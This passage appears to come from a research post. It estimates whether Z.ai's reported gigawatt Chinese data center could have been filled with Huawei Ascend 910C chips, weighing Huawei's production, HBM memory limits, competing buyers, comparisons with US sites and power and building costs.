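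The site would have needed an implausible share of Huawei's sales to be full in July. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, estimate that Huawei had sold 907,000 910Cs by the end of March 2026, and they allow four months between sale and use. A full site would have taken 63% of those chips (50% to 76% across the range in the earlier table). Horinger, Huawei's own flagship data center, had taken about 11% by August.

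Huawei could not have responded quickly to a large order either. JP Morgan estimates that turning a wafer into a finished Ascend takes about eight months, as Tom's Hardware reported. With four more months for installation, a chip running in July 2026 would have started production around July 2025.

Production in 2026 is larger but still small relative to such a site. Epoch's estimate of 1.5 million Ascends includes only 430,000 910Cs. Bloomberg had reported a plan for about 600,000, according to Gulf News' *Huawei to double output of AI chip as Nvidia wavers in China*, but one full site would use almost all of even that number.

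Counting in H100-equivalents gives a fairer test because it accounts for the mix of chips. One H100-equivalent is the peak computing of one Nvidia H100, and a 910C provides 0.76 to 0.79 of that. Epoch estimates Huawei's 2026 output at 880,000 H100-equivalents. A site filled with 910Cs would have about 450,000 H100-equivalents, or half of that output. Nvidia could fill the same site with 7% of the 5.9 million chips that Epoch expects it to make in 2026.

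Huawei's rivals could not easily fill the site instead. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei accounts for 80% of domestic AI computing production, so all the others together produce about 220,000 H100-equivalents a year. Their chips may provide less computing per watt than Huawei's, in which case fewer H100-equivalents would use up the site's power. Epoch AI's *Alibaba Zhangbei* describes a Chinese site with Nvidia H20s that has only 189 H100-equivalents per megawatt. At that efficiency, filling the site would still take about 157,000 H100-equivalents, or 71% of the rivals' combined annual output.

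Analysts disagree about whether Huawei is short of processor dies. Tom's Hardware pointed to the high utilization of SMIC's production lines, but SemiAnalysis expected SMIC to have capacity for 60,000 advanced wafers a month in 2026, and calculated that 20,000 would be enough for millions of Ascend dies. Memory is a harder limit to overcome. Half a million 910Cs need 4 million HBM stacks, nearly a third of China's original stockpile of foreign HBM. Epoch estimates that Huawei would produce only about 1 million H100-equivalents a year by 2028 if it used only Chinese-made HBM.

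Z.ai also has to compete with other buyers:

- A data center at Ulanqab, built by the operator VNET, may belong to ByteDance. Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* projects that it will grow from 123,000 H100-equivalents to 388,000 by the third quarter of 2027. The increase would take about 350,000 more 910Cs.
- DeepSeek is planning a cluster of Ascend 950DTs on the scale of a gigawatt, according to Gerke, in *Huawei Ascend 950DT*. At Epoch's power figure, a gigawatt site could take about 467,000 of these chips, and Epoch expects Huawei to make 320,000 in 2026.
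- Meituan says it trained a model on 50,000 domestic accelerators, a claim examined in Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims*.

By September, demand within China had grown so far beyond supply that Huawei shelved its plans to sell the chips abroad (Shilov, 2026, *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply*). If Z.ai's site received 11% of Huawei's 2026 production, the share of the 910Cs that Horinger received, it would get about 165,000 chips, which would use about 240 megawatts, or 29% of the site's IT power. At that rate, the site would take three and a half years to fill.

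ChinaTalk put the price of a CloudMatrix at about $8 million, so 1,488 of them would cost about $11.9 billion, more than the roughly $9 billion Z.ai raised between July and September. A landlord or cloud company could pay for the hardware, but it would need customers able to rent all of it.

### US sites of similar size

Epoch publishes estimates of power and computing for the largest American sites, so the hypothetical full site can be set beside real ones.

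| Site | Main chips | Date of estimate | IT power | H100-equivalents | Per megawatt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle | Amazon Trainium | November 2026 | 1,037 MW | 818,000 | 789 |
| Colossus 2 | Nvidia B200, B300 | August 2026 | 946 MW | 1,112,000 | 1,175 |
| OpenAI Stargate Abilene | Nvidia GB200 | November 2026 | 824 MW | 1,019,000 | 1,237 |
| VNET Bayin Ulanqab | Ascend 910C | October 2026 | 221 MW | 123,000 | 557 |
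| Huawei Horinger | Ascend 910C | November 2026 | 170 MW | 81,000 | 476 |
| Z.ai's site, if full of 910Cs | Ascend 910C | Hypothetical | 833 MW | 451,000 | 541 |

The computing figures for New Carlisle and Abilene come from an undated Epoch AI page that lists the same power for both sites as the November ranking. The page lists Colossus 2 at 1,246 megawatts and 1,475,000 H100-equivalents, higher than Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* gave in August, probably because the site was growing fast. State of AI Report's *Compute Index Sources*, citing Elon Musk, counted 550,000 Nvidia chips there in late September, with another 440,000 announced.

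At full capacity, Z.ai's site would have about 40% of the computing that Colossus 2 had in August, and 55% of New Carlisle's. These ratios are approximate because the underlying estimates are uncertain. Epoch says its power estimates fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80% of the time, and Cottier and Bye's 90% range for Horinger runs from 36,000 to 141,000 H100-equivalents. The difference between the two Ascend sites is well within the error of these estimates.

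Chips also arrive much faster at the American sites. Oracle told investors it had delivered 131,000 chips to Abilene in the three months to August, according to the State of AI Report. If those chips were GB200s, their combined peak throughput equals that of about 420,000 910Cs, nearly as many as Epoch expects Huawei to make in 2026.

A full site would be the largest in China, with almost four times the computing of VNET's. Cottier and Bye searched broadly across the country's main data center hubs and studied the leading candidates closely. They found only two sites likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger, which were VNET's and another Huawei site, at Wuhu. They published their findings in mid-November, four months after Z.ai reportedly finished its site.

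Epoch could have missed a gigawatt site, since it does not claim to cover every site, but one that large is hard to hide. The four buildings at Horinger with heavy cooling have an estimated capacity of 286 megawatts, so a gigawatt site of the same design would need about a dozen such buildings, with rows of cooling towers on the roofs. Epoch could more easily miss a site running at a tenth of its capacity, because it judges whether a building is in use by signs such as moving fans and water vapor.

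### Whether cheap power and land make up for it

The usual reply to per-watt comparisons is that China has electricity to spare. SemiAnalysis calls the CloudMatrix's power use relevant but "not a limiting factor in China", which since 2011 has added generating capacity equal to that of the whole US grid. Fortune (2026) found that power costs less in China than in many parts of the US, partly because China has invested in generation and transmission. ChinaTalk assumed that industrial power costs 6 cents per kilowatt-hour and building costs $6 million per megawatt in China, compared with 9 cents and $10 million in the US.

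| Cost per petaflops of peak BF16 | CloudMatrix 384 in China | GB200 NVL72 in the US |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware | $26,700 | $14,400 |
| Building | $13,400 | $9,700 |
| Electricity for three years at full load | $3,500 | $2,300 |
| Total | $43,600 | $26,400 |

These figures assume a PUE of 1.2. The reply is right that electricity matters little, since it is only 8% of the total Chinese cost. If a CloudMatrix used as little power per operation as Nvidia's rack, its owner would save about $600,000 over three years on an $8 million machine. The building matters more, because an inefficient machine also needs more transformers and cooling, and cheap construction only partly offsets that.

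Hardware accounts for most of the difference. ChinaTalk warned that its results depend heavily on hardware prices, which suppliers rarely disclose. The American column is also of limited use to Z.ai, which can't legally buy the Nvidia rack.

Nvidia's peak performance is 3.2 times higher per chip and 2.3 times higher per watt. The gap per watt matters more to a company that is short of electricity, but Z.ai seems to have a gigawatt available and too few chips to use it, so the gap per chip matters more to it. Cheap power can't increase the number of chips that Huawei makes, and the Council on Foreign Relations expects China's chip shortage to get worse as demand for computing grows.

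Other Chinese operators have already had trouble filling their data centers. ChinaTalk reported that many of the country's data centers were idle, partly because they lacked advanced chips and partly because there was not yet enough demand. It also reported that Tencent had cut its capital spending by a quarter because it could not get enough chips. Even in the new district around Horinger, one of China's main data center hubs, only about 76% of the racks were reportedly occupied.
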